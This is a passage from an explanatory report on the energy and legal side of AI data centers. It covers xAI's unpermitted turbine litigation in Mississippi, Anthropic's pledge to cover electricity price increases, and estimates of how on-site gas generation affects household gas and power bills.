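The main precedent is in Southaven, Mississippi, just south of Memphis. In July 2025, xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech acquired a site there to power xAI's Colossus 2 data center, about a mile away in Tennessee. Four days after xAI described its plans, the state's environmental regulator told the company that the first turbines didn't need permits. The regulator considered them "mobile" because each sat on a trailer, and "temporary" because each would stay for less than 12 months.

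xAI had 18 turbines on the site by the end of August, 27 by December and 33 by mid-April 2026, according to the NAACP's brief. By June there were 57, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026), which relayed Mississippi Today's reporting from court filings. Each of the trailer-mounted turbines weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, by the plaintiffs' account in Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*.

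The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI had built a major source of pollution without a permit. They calculate that the 27 turbines, which have a capacity of at least 495 MW, could emit 1,733 tons of NOx a year, and that the 33 turbines could emit 2,508 tons. They say that only the 14 smallest of the 33 had adequate NOx controls. Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, says on its case page, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, that the plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school.

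These figures come from the plaintiffs' side and assume that the turbines run all year, so actual emissions may be much lower. The NOx rate itself is plausible. Applying it to the electricity Anthropic's generators could produce gives about 4,800 tons, which is within the range calculated above for machines without SCR.

The permit that MZX Tech obtained in March 2026 covers a different set of turbines, with pollution controls. Those would emit about 425 tons of NOx a year, according to the brief. But MZX's modeling showed effects up to 20 km away that exceeded the levels regulators treat as significant. In April, the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026), which also represents the NAACP, appealed the permit. It argued that the state should have required offsets because the Memphis area fails the federal smog standard.

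xAI's defense is that it relied on the regulator's view that the turbines were mobile and temporary. It also argued that the Constitution doesn't allow private groups to bring this kind of lawsuit under the Clean Air Act.

The federal government has taken xAI's side. On 15 June, the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, with a supporting declaration from the Pentagon. The court refused on 19 October (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The department then brought a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the lawsuit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

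On 30 October, Judge Debra M. Brown rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She found that the turbines are not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi adopted, and that the regulator's opinion doesn't bind the court. She also upheld the right of private groups to sue. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) pointed out that the decision lets the case continue but doesn't settle whether xAI broke the law.

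The NAACP wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation lasting a year would cost at most $45 million, much less than the roughly $480 million a month that Anthropic might lose by waiting for power for a 1 GW data center, as estimated earlier. But if the court treated each of 27 turbines as a separate violation, a year's penalties could reach $1.2 billion. An order to shut down the turbines could cost even more.

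Residents have separately sued xAI and its current owner, SpaceX, over noise from the plant. In a proposed class action, they say it has reduced their quality of life and the value of their homes, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. The companies have asked the court to dismiss several of the claims.

Anthropic isn't a defendant in the NAACP case, although it rents computing from SpaceX data centers near Memphis. Its generators are less likely to cause the same legal dispute if it gets permits before installing them. Judge Brown's ruling makes it riskier for any company to start without permits by arguing that its turbines are "mobile", but the ruling doesn't bind courts in other states. The government has appealed to the Fifth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in Texas. That appeal concerns the government's role in the case, so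 it may not settle whether such turbines need permits.

### What did Anthropic promise about electricity bills?

Data centers can raise other people's electricity bills in two main ways. Utilities may spread the cost of new lines and substations across all their customers, and extra demand can raise the market price of power. A Bloomberg analysis quoted by Willison (2026) found that wholesale electricity near data centers cost as much as 267% more than five years earlier. Data centers were not the only cause of that increase, and wholesale power is only part of a household's bill.

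On 11 February 2026, Anthropic promised to cover the electricity price increases that its data centers cause for consumers. It said it would pay 100% of the cost of the grid upgrades needed to connect them, through higher monthly charges on its own electricity. It also said it would work to bring new power plants online to match its demand. Until those plants are running, it promised to work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand raises prices, and to cover that amount.

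The commitments apply directly to data centers that partners develop for Anthropic. Anthropic promised only to explore further ways to address the effect on prices where it leases space in existing data centers, but it still gets most of its computing through landlords and cloud providers.

The promise on grid upgrades is easy to check, since utilities calculate the cost of each connection. Estimating how much one customer raises the market price is much harder because it requires a model of what prices would have been without that customer, and experts can reasonably disagree about the answer. Anthropic's announcement gave no method for making this estimate.

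*Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs* (Plautz, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was drafting a similar agreement for large technology companies at the time. The draft called for the companies to pay for their electric infrastructure, sign long-term power contracts and accept rates that wouldn't raise nearby residents' electricity prices.

The generators could help Anthropic keep its promise. A data center that makes all its own power needs few or no grid upgrades and doesn't compete with households for electricity. But it pays nothing toward the existing grid. If a 1 GW data center paid $10 per megawatt-hour toward lines with spare capacity, other customers would pay about $88 million less a year. On-site power therefore protects households best where the grid has no spare capacity.

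### What about gas bills?

Anthropic's generators would burn natural gas, which people also use to heat their homes and other power plants use to make electricity. The pledge doesn't mention gas prices, so if the generators raised them, Anthropic would have no stated obligation to households that heat with gas.

The effect on electricity bills is less clear. More expensive gas tends to raise the price of grid power, and Anthropic could reasonably count this among the "demand-driven price effects" it promised to cover. But it made that promise for cases where new generation doesn't yet meet demand, and it could argue that its own generators count as new generation.

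Anthropic's generators alone would probably have a small effect. The table is based on US gas production of 110 billion cubic feet a day, a starting price of $3 per MMBtu, and a 3% rise in the gas price for each 1% of additional demand. The 3% figure is only illustrative, because the actual rise depends on how quickly producers drill new wells. The household in the table uses 60 MMBtu of gas and 10,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. Its electricity price follows the fuel cost of a gas plant that uses 7.5 MMBtu per megawatt-hour.

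| On-site gas generation | Gas used per day (cubic feet) | Gas price rise per MMBtu | Added household cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 1.7 GW | 0.28 billion | $0.02 | $3 |
| Enverus's forecast for 2030 | 1.3 billion | $0.11 | $15 |
| 40 GW | 6.6 billion | $0.54 | $75 |

The 40 GW case could happen if 20% to 25% of the 177 GW of planned gas capacity goes ahead. Together, those plants would raise bills noticeably, even though no single company's plant would. Company-by-company pledges are therefore poorly suited to the problem, because each company could truthfully say its own share was tiny.

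These figures overstate the effect of generating on site, because the same data centers would also increase gas use if they drew on the grid. Better Data Center Project's estimate that 87% of Anthropic's power will come from gas includes a lot of grid power. If efficient combined-cycle gas plants met all the extra demand, they would burn roughly a quarter to a third less gas than Anthropic's generators. Most of the pressure on gas prices therefore comes from building the data centers at all.

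Local effects could be larger than these national averages. If a data center takes the last spare space on a pipeline, nearby gas prices can jump on cold days, when households need gas most. Gas utilities usually reserve pipeline space for their customers, which protects them against shortages but not necessarily against higher prices.

### The case for building such plants

The strongest argument for on-site plants is that they keep very large new loads, here 1.0 to 1.3 GW, off a crowded grid. Anthropic has separately promised to invest in systems that cut its data centers' power use when demand peaks.

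Local governments also gain from construction. Anthropic says its current data center projects will create thousands of construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones. The permanent jobs are few for projects that cost billions of dollars, but a plant with several hundred engines would need mechanics as long as it ran.

Tax revenue could matter more. If a county and its schools taxed $3.4 billion of equipment at 1.5% of its value, they would collect about $51 million in the first year and less as the machines aged. That money could pay for a lot in a rural county. But local governments often waive much of the tax to attract data centers, so the amount would depend on what Anthropic or its landlord negotiated.

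The people who breathe the generators' exhaust don't always live in the places that receive the tax revenue. For example, xAI's turbines are in Mississippi, but the data center they power, which holds the expensive chips, is across the state line in Tennessee.
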